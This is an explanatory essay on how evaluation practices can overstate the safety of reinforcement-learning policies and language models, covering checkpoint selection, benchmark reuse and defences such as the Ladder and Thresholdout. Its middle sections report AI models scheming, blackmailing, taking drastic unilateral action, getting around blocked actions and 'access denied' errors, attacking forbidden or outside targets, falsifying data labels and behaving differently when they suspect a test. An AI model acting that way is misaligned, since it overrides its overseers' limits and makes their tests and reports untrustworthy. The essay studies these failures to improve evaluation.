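The method depends on its cost estimate. In the offline version, four neural networks trained on the records each estimate the cost. To be cautious, the method uses the average of their estimates plus twice the standard deviation.

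An appendix describes a "hybrid" version that can evaluate cost in a simulator. It can also run the current policy for a limited number of episodes, then use the results to judge the policy's safety and improve the estimates. Guo and colleagues consider this within the scope of offline reinforcement learning as long as the number of episodes is strictly limited. They don't give the number or say which version produced their main results, in which their policy met the limit on all four tasks, with normalized costs from 0.00 to 0.89.

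The paper discloses that its method can use online tests, but not whether the main results relied on them or, if so, how many were used. If the results didn't rely on online tests, the paper could have said so in one sentence.

Whether the three claims hold depends on which version is used. If a hospital used the offline version, no patient would be exposed during training. If it ran the policy on its ward to improve the cost estimates, the exposure claim would be false, because patients would receive doses from a half-trained policy so that the developers could find out whether it was dangerous. The hospital could protect patients by using a simulator instead, if it had one.

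The performance claim can hold for either version if the developers test the finished policy on new episodes. But Guo and colleagues don't report how many seeds or test episodes they used, so it's unclear how far the true cost might be from 0.89.

The procedure claim holds at most for the offline version, and only if its settings didn't come from online tests. An engineer with only records could run that version but wouldn't know whether the published costs apply to it. The method may be safe without online access, but the results don't establish that.

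The paper also contains a mathematical bound on cost, which might seem to make online tests unnecessary:

V_c(new) ≤ V_c(recorded) + (c_max + γ·ε_adv)·√(2·ε_dist) / (1 − γ)²

V_c is a policy's expected discounted cost, c_max is the largest possible cost in one step, and ε_dist measures how far the new policy is from the recorded one. ε_adv depends on how the two policies' actions compare on cost. With the paper's discount factor of 0.99, dividing by (1 − γ)² multiplies the rest by 10,000. If a step can cost at most 1, the total discounted cost can't exceed 100, so even when ε_adv is zero, the bound is informative only if ε_dist is below 0.00005, which means the policies are almost identical. Koirala and colleagues prove a similar bound with the same factor. A hospital couldn't use either bound to determine whether a usefully different policy is safe.

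### How averages hide unsafe policies

Chemingui and colleagues report that only their method meets a strict cost limit of 5 on all eight of their main tasks. In one of these, DroneRun, a simulated drone has to fly fast within set boundaries. Their method's normalized cost on this task is 0.68, with a standard deviation of 1.18 across three seeds, and they mark the method as safe in the results table.

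The average and standard deviation are enough to work out the three results. An average of 0.68 means that the three costs add up to 2.04. Since costs can't be negative, their standard deviation can be at most 1.18, when one cost is 2.04 and the others are zero. The reported standard deviation is about that large, so two of the policies must have incurred almost no cost, while the third incurred about twice the limit. A hospital using this method would deploy one policy, with a one-in-three chance of getting the unsafe one.

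Chemingui and colleagues also report results for six seeds, including the original three. The six-seed average for DroneRun is 0.74, still within the limit. But the two sets of results are inconsistent. On DroneCircle, a similar task, the original three costs add up to about 0.69 and all six add up to about 0.12, which is impossible if the six include the original results. Either the first three runs came out differently the second time or the table contains a mistake.

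DSRL's averaging over cost limits can also hide violations. Suppose a policy has the same cost C whichever limit applies. Its score is then

(C/10 + C/20 + C/40) / 3 ≈ 0.058·C

A policy with a cost of 17 scores just under 1 and counts as safe, even though it exceeds the strictest limit by 70%. Any score above about 0.58 means the policy broke that limit. The method of Koirala and colleagues ignores the cost limit during training, so the 0.58 threshold applies to it if they scored the same policies against all three limits. Its scores of 0.60 on DroneCircle, one of the tasks with the relaxed setting, and 0.62 on CarPush2 both count as safe.

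Averaging over tasks also hides high costs on individual tasks. In the DSRL paper, a method that copies only the safe recorded episodes has an average normalized cost of 0.58 on the nine driving tasks, but 3.25 on one of them. Researchers could avoid most of these problems by also reporting the worst seed's results, the cost at each limit, and the share of episodes that exceeded that limit.

### Why a pass mark is fragile

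A learning method can often tolerate errors in its reward estimates. If it overestimates every action by the same amount, it still picks the right one. Guo and colleagues point out that cost is different, because the method must determine whether the policy is over the limit, not just which action is better. A cost estimate that is slightly too low can make an unsafe policy look acceptable.

Small changes to settings can have a similar effect. This is how the method of Chemingui and colleagues did on DroneRun when they changed one setting at a time:

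| Setting | Reward | Normalized cost | Counts as safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published settings | 0.32 | 0.68 | Yes |
| Strongest penalty 2, not 5 | 0.43 | 1.93 | No |
| Strongest penalty 10, not 5 | 0.33 | 0.38 | Yes |
| Evenly spaced penalties | 0.39 | 1.95 | No |
| Penalty updated every step, not every 10 | 0.34 | 1.10 | No |
| Penalty updated every 100 steps, not every 10 | 0.27 | 3.72 | No |

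Reward stays between 0.27 and 0.43, but the highest cost is almost ten times the lowest, and four of the five changes make the method fail. The results vary so much between seeds that some of these passes and failures may be due to chance. There's no sign that the published settings were picked to pass this particular task, since a stronger penalty did better on it. But a developer could easily find settings that pass by trying a few in the simulator, while a hospital with only records couldn't tell which settings would pass.

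Luck matters more when developers can try many candidates. Suppose ten policies all have a true normalized cost of 1.1, which is unsafe, and measurement errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.2. Each policy has a 31% chance of measuring 1 or less, and the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.69¹⁰, or more than 97%. The developers can then report an unsafe policy as safe.

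The same luck matters less for return than for safety. If ten policies all have a true return of 50 and the measurement error is 2, the highest score will be about 53. A user who picks that policy gets slightly less return than promised, but the policy still works about as well as the others. With a cost limit, a similarly small error can make an unsafe policy appear safe.

Developers usually also want the highest reward among the policies that pass. Liu and colleagues found that higher rewards tend to come with higher costs in many of their tasks, so this preference favors policies close to the limit, where a small error matters most.

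Aiming well below the limit as a precaution can reduce the reward. On DroneCircle, doubling the strongest penalty cut the normalized cost from 0.23 to 0.00 but also cut the reward from 0.49 to 0.37. A margin in one simulator also doesn't guarantee safety in another, still less in an intensive-care ward, which differs much more from any simulator. Liu and colleagues found that many methods stayed safe on Bullet Safety Gym's circle tasks but failed on almost identical ones in Safety Gymnasium. They attribute this to differences in episode length and simulation steps.

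## Choosing which checkpoint to release

A developer who fixes every hyperparameter in advance and trains only once can still have dozens of policies to choose from, because each checkpoint is a slightly different policy. Later checkpoints are sometimes worse than earlier ones. If the developer runs twenty checkpoints in the simulator and keeps the best, the online evaluation budget is twenty, even though the developer tried only one combination of settings.

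Suppose training has levelled off, and the true returns of the twenty checkpoints vary around 50 with a standard deviation of 3. Measurement errors in the simulator have a standard deviation of 4. If all this variation is independent and normally distributed, the measured returns have a standard deviation of 5 (since 3² + 4² = 5²). The highest measured return will average about 59, but the true return of that checkpoint will average only about 53. A checkpoint chosen without using the measurements, such as the last one, will have a true return of 50 on average.

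The best checkpoint's score is therefore about six points too high. The developer could correct this by running that checkpoint again on new episodes. The other three points are a real improvement, but a hospital with no simulator can't get them and should expect 50. In practice, neighboring checkpoints resemble each other, so twenty of them vary less than twenty separate policies would, and both the overestimate and the improvement will be smaller.

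Always reporting the last checkpoint, as Chemingui and colleagues do, avoids the problem as long as nobody used the simulator to decide when training should end. A researcher who watches the return in the simulator and then sets training to end at its peak has picked the best checkpoint, even if the report truthfully calls it the last one. The last checkpoint may also happen to be a bad one. Researchers can reduce the effect of luck by reporting the average score of the last several checkpoints, which is roughly what a user who stops at about the same time should expect.

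Training a large language model also produces a series of checkpoints, which developers often call snapshots. Developers test snapshots for dangerous or dishonest behavior and try not to release one that does badly. A model that misbehaves in 2% of scenarios of a given kind has a 13% chance of passing a test of 100 such scenarios without a failure. If developers test ten equally bad snapshots, and the results are independent, there is a 76% chance that at least one gets a perfect score. They could then release that snapshot, which would still misbehave in 2% of scenarios.

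### The argument over Claude Opus 4

In May 2025 Anthropic released two language models, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Developers often publish a new model with a *system card*, a document that describes how they tested it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for these models was its first to include a detailed assessment of *alignment*, or how well a model's aims and behavior match what its developers intended.

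One critic doubted that the process behind the card would have stopped Anthropic from releasing a misaligned model. As the critic understood it, Anthropic ran the same tests on many snapshots during training and used the results to guide further training. The critic also inferred an unwritten rule that Anthropic would keep training until a snapshot did well on enough of the tests, then release it. If this is right, Anthropic would only release models that passed most of its tests, so a pass would be weak evidence that the model was aligned.

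The critic described two kinds of bad model that could pass the tests. A deceptive model might recognize the tests and behave well so that Anthropic would release it. A model that wasn't deceptive might have stopped behaving badly only in situations like those tested, and still behave badly in slightly different ones. The critic thought this second problem was already common, since users can easily get around every chatbot's safety training. The critic strongly doubted that Opus 4 was deceptive, but said that very little of this doubt came from the card, because a company that had released a deceptive model by mistake might have published much the same document.

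Some details in the card made this worry more concrete. Anthropic had hired Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, to look for blind spots in Anthropic's own assessment. A passage quoted in *Notes on Claude 4 System Card* shows that Apollo examined "an early snapshot". Apollo found so much scheming that it advised against deploying that snapshot, even inside the company. It did not test the model that Anthropic released. Anthropic believed the released model would have done better, and it may well have been right, but it was presumably relying on its own tests, which the critic doubted.

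Opus 4 also sometimes remarked that a scenario looked artificial. Anthropic counted these remarks in one kind of test and found them rare, but a model can recognize a test without mentioning it. Anthropic acknowledged that it didn't know whether the remarks reflected a broader difference in how the model behaves in simulated and real settings.

The critic wanted Anthropic to keep some tests out of development and run them only on the final snapshot. But the critic also noted that if the final snapshot fails, the developers will presumably try to fix the problem, and the test will then have guided development.

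A co-author of the alignment assessment replied that Anthropic had mostly searched for inputs that made the model behave badly, rather than using fixed tests. People and automated tools did the searching and adapted it as they went. This search revealed that Opus 4 sometimes took drastic action on its own initiative, such as whistleblowing. Anthropic never built a dedicated set of tests for this behavior.

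Anthropic also did nothing about Opus 4 resorting to blackmail in some scenarios, beyond some training that it hoped would make the model better behaved in general. The researchers didn't understand why the blackmail happened. They could have trained the model on scenarios closely resembling the test, but they considered this an unacceptably narrow patch. The co-author at first wrote that Anthropic had done nothing about the drastic actions either, then corrected this to say that Anthropic had tried something, but doubted that it had much effect. The co-author agreed that the critic's description did fit more routine matters, such as training the model to refuse harmful requests.

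This is a good answer for blackmail. Anthropic didn't train on scenarios like those in the test, so the results, though unflattering, are still a fair guide to how the model behaves in similar scenarios. The most suspect results are good scores on tests that developers used repeatedly.

The reply is a weaker defense of the released model's good results. As the co-author conceded, adaptive testing doesn't remove the problem. Developers who keep revising a model until their best search finds nothing wrong have selected a model that passes that search, and it may still have faults the search can't find. This problem takes longer to develop than it would with a fixed list of tests, because the model must pass on many new inputs. The co-author added that Anthropic hadn't iterated very hard against this assessment, and agreed that its methods would be insufficient for future models that can hide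 their aims.

Another co-author described the stopping rule differently, saying that the team continued until it was reasonably confident that no remaining problem was serious enough to delay the launch. When the team had used one test heavily in training, it gave more attention to others, but it didn't deliberately set any test aside until the end. This co-author also saw an advantage in testing many snapshots, because a model that was learning to deceive would very likely have slipped up at some point. That advantage depends on taking the failures of earlier snapshots seriously. Apollo's results from the early snapshot were the kind of warning that this method should produce. Later training could have removed the scheming or taught the model to hide it, and Apollo could have helped to settle which by repeating its tests on the final model.

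### From assessment to safety case

The co-authors also pointed out that the assessment was not a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to deploy. The first co-author said a safety case for Opus 4 would have relied mainly on its abilities being too limited to cause a catastrophe, even if it tried its hardest or someone with a basic technical background misused it. The co-author didn't think the model was aligned well enough to base the case mostly on alignment, and thought it was reasonable to feel nervous after reading the card.

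This defence gets weaker as models become more capable, and Anthropic soon began using alignment assessments in arguments about safety. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) describes a 60-page report on how Opus 4 might sabotage people's work or cause catastrophic harm, which took six months and required information from hundreds of people. In the report, Anthropic (2025) drew on alignment audits, tests of ability and monitoring data. Anthropic concluded that the same argument covered the later Opus 4.1, but not Sonnet 4.5 or Haiku 4.5. Developers therefore can't assume that a safety argument about one version carries over to the next.

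Anthropic wrote a similar report for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, lists the report's general claims. One was that the alignment assessment had found no evidence of dangerous, coherent misaligned goals. Another was that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be capable of hiding such goals from an assessment like this. The assessment had thus become part of the argument for safety. METR disagreed with Anthropic mainly about the assessment's sensitivity, or how likely it was to detect a problem if there was one. The critic of the Claude 4 card had raised much the same question.

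### Discarding failures or training them away

Suppose developers have a fairly good test for misalignment, and a model fails it. They could throw the model away and train a new one by a different method, or keep training the same model until it passes. One argument is that throwing away models that fail preserves the test's value, while training against the test destroys it.

The argument starts with a list of training ideas, of which 10% produce an aligned model. The test passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones. If the developers train 100 models using ideas from the list, about 10 will be aligned, and 9 of those will pass. About 90 will be misaligned, and 9 of those will also pass. Half of the 18 models that pass are aligned, so developers who release the first model that passes have a 50% chance of releasing an aligned one, up from 10% without the test.

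Now suppose they instead penalize models for failing the test during training. If a misaligned model needs only a slight change to pass, training may make that change and leave the misalignment in place. Every model would then pass, but only 10% would be aligned. This is a bit like testing strangers' French with a question published the day before instead of a surprise question.

The 50% follows from the assumptions, but the 10% is a guess about how training works. The penalty might instead make some misaligned models aligned, in which case the figure would be higher.

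Choosing among snapshots could also favor models that hide their faults, though probably less strongly than training against a test would. Language models often write out their reasoning before answering, and developers can read it for signs of misbehavior, such as taking forbidden shortcuts. If developers release the snapshot whose reasoning mentions the fewest shortcuts, they favor snapshots that take fewer shortcuts but also ones that leave more of their shortcuts unmentioned.

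The case for discarding failures depends on how often ideas produce an aligned model and how accurate the test is. If only 1% of ideas produce an aligned model, and aligned models are twice as likely as misaligned ones to pass, a model that passes has only a 2% chance of being aligned. With the original, more accurate test, the chance would be about 8%. Passing a second test of that same quality would raise it to 45%, if the two tests make mistakes independently.

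Developers also look at what did well and try something similar, which is partway toward training against the test. Researchers who tune image classifiers and other ordinary systems this way can overfit to the scores, but usually much less than they would by training on them.

The assumption that matters most for choosing snapshots is that each new model is an independent attempt. Perhaps alignment is easy and nearly every idea works, or perhaps it is hard and hardly any do. Take the extreme case, in which there is a 10% chance that every idea works and a 90% chance that none does. The first model to pass then has these chances of being aligned:

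| Models that failed before it | If ideas work independently | If all ideas work or none does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 50% | 10% |
| 2 | 50% | 1.2% |

Earlier failures don't matter if each idea works or fails independently, but if either all the ideas work or none do, each failure is evidence that none do, and a pass after two failures is probably a false positive. Developers who keep trying will eventually get a pass whether or not any of their ideas work. An outsider who hears only that the released model passed should therefore put the chance of alignment at 10%, the same as before any testing.

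Snapshots from a single training run share their data, their training method and most of their history, so they are probably much closer to all passing or all failing together than to being independent. A company that reports a pass should therefore also report how many earlier snapshots failed the same test, which is the language-model equivalent of reporting an online evaluation budget.

A published response to the argument for discarding failures makes a different objection, which is that training on a test can sometimes be better. It uses Bayes' rule, which gives the effect of a pass on the odds of alignment:

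odds after a pass = odds before × P(pass if aligned) / P(pass if misaligned)

In the original example, the odds that the model is aligned are 1 to 9 before the test, and an aligned model is nine times as likely to pass as a misaligned one, so the odds after a pass are even. If training on the test makes every model pass, the fraction on the right falls to 1 and the test becomes useless. But if the same training raises the proportion of aligned models from 10% to 60%, the released model has a 60% chance of being aligned, compared with 50% after a pass without the training. The response suggests that this might happen if developers use the test early, while the model's values are still forming and it can't yet fool anyone.

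Training models until one passes would also be expensive. With an 18% pass rate, developers would have to train between five and six on average to get one that passed, and few companies could afford to discard several of their largest training runs. The response also recommends using failures to learn which ideas to abandon, which is more efficient than drawing again from the same list.

The response is right that neither approach is always better. But developers who have trained on their test can no longer use it to find out whether the proportion of aligned models rose to 60% or stayed at 10%. They would need another test they hadn't trained on.

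### Snapshots in recent system cards

Apollo's early snapshot of Opus 4 was far from the finished model, but in more recent cases testers have worked with versions closer to release. When Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, it reported that an automated assessment had found a low level of misaligned behavior in Mythos 5. It expected similar results for Fable 5 because the two are the same underlying model. This inference is safer than one from an early snapshot to a finished model because it doesn't depend on the effects of further training.

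In the card for the next version, Fable 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic therefore became less confident because of problems during tests of dangerous abilities, rather than because of a worse score on its alignment assessment.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes two alignment tests that OpenAI built after Astra's training was complete, so the results can't have influenced that training. In one, a second AI model has just blocked an action as unsafe, and the tested model must accept the decision or find a safer alternative. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to get around the block in 5% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, and Astra never did. The other test presents obstacles such as "access denied" errors. Sol tried to get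 around these 64% of the time and Astra 19%.

These are better evidence than scores on tests that OpenAI used during training. They also show why the report has to include timing, since a reader couldn't otherwise tell which of a dozen good scores came from new tests. OpenAI added a clarification about this to the card six days after publishing it.

OpenAI also tested whether Astra would resist *jailbreaks*, inputs designed to get a model to give harmful help despite its safety training. Other AI models generated the attacks. Half of the fixed attacks came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to produce training data, and separate attackers could adapt during a conversation. This makes it less likely that Astra had merely learned to recognize the attackers it trained against.

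Another test placed a tempting but forbidden target next to extremely difficult hacking tasks. OpenAI built it after an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, in which earlier models seriously misbehaved on similar tasks. OpenAI did not create training scenarios to match the test, but it did penalize cheating more generally in training. Sol attacked the forbidden target in 55.4% of runs at its highest setting, and Astra never did.

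The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, got a less reassuring result from its own new test. It gave Astra difficult simulated hacking tasks in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, for example by trying to insert malicious code into other people's software. When the instructions more clearly ruled out internet access, it still did so in 2 of 500. Peeking probably doesn't explain why this didn't show up in OpenAI's test, since OpenAI says it didn't train for that test. More likely, the two tests tempted Astra in different ways. A perfect score on one new test is therefore only modest evidence of how a model will do on the next.

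The Institute's own result is also uncertain, because Astra often considered whether the environment was a simulation and sometimes spotted mistakes in it. A model that attacks only when it has identified the environment as simulated would be less worrying than the figures suggest.

Apollo also tested Astra, this time using what OpenAI describes as a "near-final, representative version". Over three days, it looked for deception and sabotage in six simulated environments. In one of them, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 41% of samples at one high reasoning setting and 51% at the highest. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way. Testing a nearly finished model makes the results more relevant, but they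 are still of limited use if the model can tell it is being tested.

OpenAI changed GPT-6.2 Astra in response to outside testing shortly before release. SecureBio, which studies biological risks, received access on October 26. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of several variants that shared one checkpoint but had different safeguards. Variants with the full safeguards refused requests for help with evading biological screening throughout the tests, but an early variant with its separate safety filters switched off rarely refused them. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a variant that refused every such request in the test. SecureBio delivered its final report on November 13, four days before OpenAI released the model and published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026).

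The outside test worked as it should, since SecureBio found a weakness and OpenAI responded to it before release. This isn't peeking, because SecureBio disclosed the sequence of events. But the later perfect score is weaker evidence than the early failure. The failure was a surprise, and it revealed something about how the model behaved without its filters. The perfect score came from a variant that OpenAI had supplied in response to the same test. It shows that the new variant handles those requests, but SecureBio would need new requests to show how far the improvement extends.

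The same is true of the alignment tests that OpenAI built after training Astra. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) appeared in October, less than two months after the original card, and covers a later model called GPT-6.1 Terra. It includes the tests with blocked actions, access warnings and forbidden targets. The first two didn't exist when OpenAI was training Astra, so it could not have used them then, but it had published Astra's results on all three by the time it released Terra.

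## Reusing one benchmark many times

A developer who picks the best of twenty checkpoints is choosing among systems that already exist. Developers also change a system in response to its score and run the same test again. This is called *adaptive reuse* of the test, and it makes each version depend on the scores of earlier ones.

Reusing a benchmark matters even if nobody sees its contents. Suppose the developers of the imaginary hospital's dosing policy test every version on the same 1,000 patient stays, seeing only the overall score and never the records. Version 12 scores slightly higher, partly because it happens to suit a few unusual patients, so they keep its changes and build version 13 on them. After fifty rounds, the policy may work better on those 1,000 stays than on the next 1,000 patients.

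A simulator can avoid much of this by generating new episodes for every test. A fixed set of questions, scenarios or patient records can't.

### How fast the error can grow

Suppose a test has n items, each scored from 0 to 1, and the developers finish all k systems before seeing any scores. The items are a random sample, so each score will be slightly off. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, give the standard bound: the probability that any of the k scores is wrong by more than ε is at most

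2k · exp(−2ε²n)

For a single system, the probability is at most 2·exp(−2ε²n), a result known as Hoeffding's inequality. With k systems, the probability that at least one score is that far off is at most k times as large. Setting the bound equal to a small probability δ and solving for ε gives

ε = √( ln(2k/δ) / (2n) )

With 1,000 systems, 10,000 items and δ = 0.05, ε is 0.023, so there is at least a 95% chance that all 1,000 scores are within 2.3 percentage points of their true values. The margin would be 1.4 points for one system and 3.0 for a million. ε grows slowly with the number of systems because that number is inside a logarithm.

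This no longer works if scores influence later systems, because the developers might have built different systems if the test had contained different items. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Guilt Free Data Reuse*, point out that the number of analyses someone *could* have run can grow exponentially with the number of adaptive choices. If each round has two possible outcomes, there are 2^k possible histories after k rounds, and the bound has to cover the systems that any of them could have led to. Replacing k with 2^k in the formula gives roughly

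ε ≈ √( k·ln 2 / (2n) )

The error can now grow with √(k/n). For k = 1,000 rounds and n = 10,000 items, the upper bound on the error is about 19 points instead of 2.3, though most developers will stay far below it.

### Getting a good score by guessing

Blum and Hardt describe a simple attack that shows the danger is real. Take a test of 10,000 yes-or-no questions with hidden answers, and someone who knows nothing about the subject:

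1. Submit 1,000 sets of answers, each chosen by flipping coins.
2. Look at the scores. About half will be slightly above 50%, by luck.
3. Throw away the sets that scored below 50%.
4. For each question, submit the answer that most of the remaining sets gave.

The remaining sets score about 50.4% on average, and the best scores about 51.6%. But a majority vote among these roughly 500 sets gets about 57% of the questions right. With 10,000 coin-flip submissions instead of 1,000, the final score would be about 71%, though accuracy on new questions would still be 50%.

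The attacker sees only the scores, and only the last submission depends on them. The 2.3-point bound would hold for someone who just picked the best of the 1,000 guesses, but combining the guesses is enough to exceed it.

An honest developer using an ordinary method can produce an effect similar to submitting coin flips. Dwork and colleagues simulated an analyst with 10,000 training examples, 10,000 test examples and 10,000 variables of pure noise. The analyst looked for variables that correlated with the label in the training data, kept those that correlated in the same direction in the test data, and combined the strongest 500 into a classifier. It scored over 63% on both datasets, although no classifier could do better than 50% on new data. This happened even though the analyst had checked every variable on separate data, which looks like good practice.

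### A holdout that rarely answers

Using a new test for every version would avoid reuse, but 1,000 versions would need 1,000 tests. Dwork and colleagues show that adding random noise to each reported score makes the number of test items needed for k versions grow roughly with √k instead of k.

Less accurate answers give more accurate conclusions because the noise keeps developers from fitting a system to the quirks of particular items. The noise comes from *differential privacy*, a method for publishing statistics about people without exposing any individual. It ensures that replacing one item in the data hardly changes the probability of any answer, so developers can't learn much about any item's quirks, however cleverly they use the answers.

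Dwork and colleagues build on this in an algorithm called Thresholdout. The developers can do anything they like with the training data, but they can reach the holdout (the reserved test data) only through the algorithm. They set a threshold, say 4 points, and a budget. For each query, Thresholdout does the following:

1. It calculates the system's score on the training data and on the holdout.
2. If the two differ by less than the threshold, with some noise added, it returns the *training* score.
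3. Otherwise, it returns the holdout score with some noise added, and reduces the budget by one.
4. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

Suppose a version scores 91 on the training data and 90 on the holdout. The developers see 91 and learn only that the two scores roughly agree. If the next version scores 94 and 82, they see something like 82.3 and learn that they have overfitted. Most queries use none of the budget, so the number of queries can be exponential in the size of the holdout, as long as the number that reveal overfitting stays well below the square of that size.

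In the experiment with pure noise, Thresholdout stopped the analyst from overfitting to the holdout. When Dwork and colleagues added 20 variables that predicted the label, the analyst still found a good classifier. But they used a lower threshold and a different kind of noise than in their proof, so the proof doesn't cover these results.

Thresholdout is hard to apply to safety tests because its budget lasts only if training and holdout scores usually agree. A language model's training data seldom resembles its safety tests, so the two scores would constantly differ and the budget would soon run out. A developer could avoid this by randomly splitting a pool of test scenarios, using one half freely and querying the other only through Thresholdout.

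### A leaderboard that shows only clear improvements

Blum and Hardt designed their own defence for machine learning competitions, in which teams submit answers repeatedly and a leaderboard shows each team's best score. Their algorithm, the Ladder, shows a new score only if it beats the previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the old one. With a margin of one point, a team might see this:

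| Submission | Real test score | Score shown |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0 | 80 |
| 2 | 80.6 | 80 |
| 3 | 76.2 | 80 |
| 4 | 81.4 | 81 |
| 5 | 81.9 | 81 |

The coin-flip attack fails here because it depends on learning which guesses did slightly better than average, and the Ladder reveals almost none of that. A score can rise by a full point at most 100 times, so even a team with a million submissions gets little new information. Blum and Hardt prove that the error of the best score shown grows no faster than (ln(kn)/n)^(1/3), even if the team can submit anything. Because of the cube root, halving the error takes about eight times as many items, compared with four times for systems fixed in advance.

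They also offer a version that sets its own margin with a rough statistical test of whether the new submission is really better. They attacked it in a simulation with 12,000 labels, 4,000 of which determined the leaderboard score. An ordinary leaderboard greatly overstated the final submission's accuracy, while the Ladder's error was no larger than expected from the luckiest of that many random guesses.

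Blum and Hardt then used the Ladder to recalculate the leaderboard of a real photo-rating contest with 1,785 submissions, and the ranking hardly changed. Because the contest had little overfitting to begin with, this result shows only that the Ladder does little damage to a sound leaderboard. The evidence that it can protect a leaderboard vulnerable to overfitting comes from the simulation.

A team can weaken the Ladder by opening several accounts and pooling what it learns. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of test items needed to guarantee a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. The same could happen inside a company if ten teams each ran their own Ladder on one safety test and shared their results.

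An even stricter version returns only one bit, indicating whether the submission beat the previous best. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) calculate its guarantee for a test of 5,000 items, with at most 50 submissions and seven improvements. The first submission always counts as an improvement, so the other six can fall among the remaining 49 submissions in about 14 million ways. The guarantee has to hold for all of them, which widens the margin of error from 2.4 points at the first improvement to 4.7 at the seventh.

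Losing this detail seems to make little difference. Bertran and colleagues had AI agents develop models for eight datasets, and the agents that received only one bit per submission did at least as well on fresh data as those that received full scores. The agents with full scores didn't noticeably overfit either, which fits other evidence that ordinary reuse often does little harm. Blum and Hardt suggest this is because researchers who respond only to clear improvements are more or less following the Ladder already.

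### When a test reports many scores

The Ladder assumes that everyone agrees on what "best" means. Safety testing usually involves several criteria, and improving one may worsen another. Suppose three dosing policies have these penalties, where lower is better:

| Policy | Pain | Low blood pressure |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 90 |
| B | 40 | 40 |
| C | 90 | 10 |

If both criteria count equally, B beats A by 40 to 50. For a doctor who cares only about blood pressure, C is best. A leaderboard that serves every user therefore has to reveal something about all three policies.

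Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, ask how large a test must be to keep such a leaderboard accurate when users can weight the criteria however they like. For any fixed number of criteria, the required number of test items grows only logarithmically with the number of submissions, k. But it grows exponentially with the number of criteria, until it reaches the order of √k. Developers would need that many items to get an accurate answer about *every* submission, so the Ladder no longer has an advantage at that point.

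The proof constructs a long series of submissions, each clearly the best under some weighting of the criteria. When a user asks for that weighting, the leaderboard has to reveal the new submission's score, which the developers can use to design the next one. With many criteria, the series can be exponentially long. Announcing only the winner's name doesn't solve the problem, because a series of comparisons can still reveal the scores. Limiting users to one criterion at a time helps a lot, because the number of possible new winners then grows only in proportion to the number of criteria.

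These results describe the worst case and leave the constants unspecified, so we can't tell from them whether ten criteria is a lot. Allouah and Duchi therefore attacked saved results from four public language-model benchmarks. For each benchmark, they picked two existing models and created thousands of "routers", programs that randomly send each question to one of the two models. They then took a majority vote among the routers that seemed to do well, much as in the coin-flip attack.

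They compared two kinds of feedback. With *overall feedback*, the attacker saw a router's total score only if it set a new record. With *task feedback*, the attacker saw a router's score on every task, unless an earlier submission was at least as good on all of them and better on one. They repeated each attack 250 times, each time splitting the questions differently between a reused test and a held-out test. A "false win" means the final router beat or tied every real model on the reused test but not on the held-out test.

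| Benchmark | Criteria | Questions in reused test | Submissions | False wins, task feedback | False wins, overall feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 5 | 1,064 | 32,768 | 93.2% | 56.0% |
| LiveBench | 6 | 204 | 2,048 | 88.4% | 76.0% |
| HELM Lite | 10 | 2,721 | 32,768 | 99.2% | 0.8% |
| Open LLM | 6 | 1,278 | 32,768 | 100% | 61.2% |

The final router never came first on the held-out questions, so every one of its wins was false.

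HELM Lite shows most clearly why the type of feedback matters. An average of 12,964 random routers per trial produced task feedback, but almost none set an overall record, so the attacker with overall feedback had almost no feedback to use.

Overall feedback was far from safe on the other three benchmarks, though. Unlike the Ladder, it had no margin, so even a tiny improvement revealed a score. When Allouah and Duchi required an improvement of more than half a point on HELM Capabilities, false wins fell to 8.4% with overall feedback but only to 66.8% with task feedback. However, a larger margin can also hide real improvements.

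Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development runs into this problem. Developers don't normally submit 32,768 random routers, but they see many separate scores for each version of a language model. They can usually also read the transcripts, which reveal far more than the feedback in these attacks. Developers need that detail to fix dangerous behavior, but it also makes later scores on those tests less trustworthy.

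### Agents that improve themselves

Some AI agents now improve their own code, prompts or training methods. They propose changes, test them on a benchmark, keep those that score better and repeat the process from there. A *false promotion* occurs when the agent keeps a change that isn't really an improvement.

*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) identifies three causes of error when a benchmark is reused. First, the best of several candidates in a round may just be the luckiest. Second, over hundreds of rounds, some test is bound to give a wrong answer. Third, later candidates depend on earlier results from the same items. Standard statistical corrections deal with the first two but assume that the third is absent.

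Their method, REUSE, is meant to handle all three. It runs the current system and a candidate on the same items and counts only those where exactly one succeeds. If the candidate were no better, it would win at most half of these on average. REUSE accepts the candidate only if the candidate's lead would be very unlikely under that assumption. It then reports to the agent only which candidate it accepted, if any.

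The threshold for "very unlikely" gets stricter as the search goes on. In round t, after p earlier promotions and with K candidates per round, each comparison gets an error allowance of

δ = α·w_t·v_p / [ C(t−1, p)·K^(p+1) ]

Here α is the acceptable chance of any error in the whole run, such as 5%. C(t−1, p) is the number of ways to choose which earlier rounds had promotions. Each promotion could have gone to any of K candidates, and there are K new ones to test, which gives K^(p+1). The weights w_t = 1/[t(t+1)] and v_p = 1/[(p+1)(p+2)] spread α over rounds and promotions so that the total never exceeds α. By default, half of δ goes to the test and half to a lower bound on how much the candidate improved.

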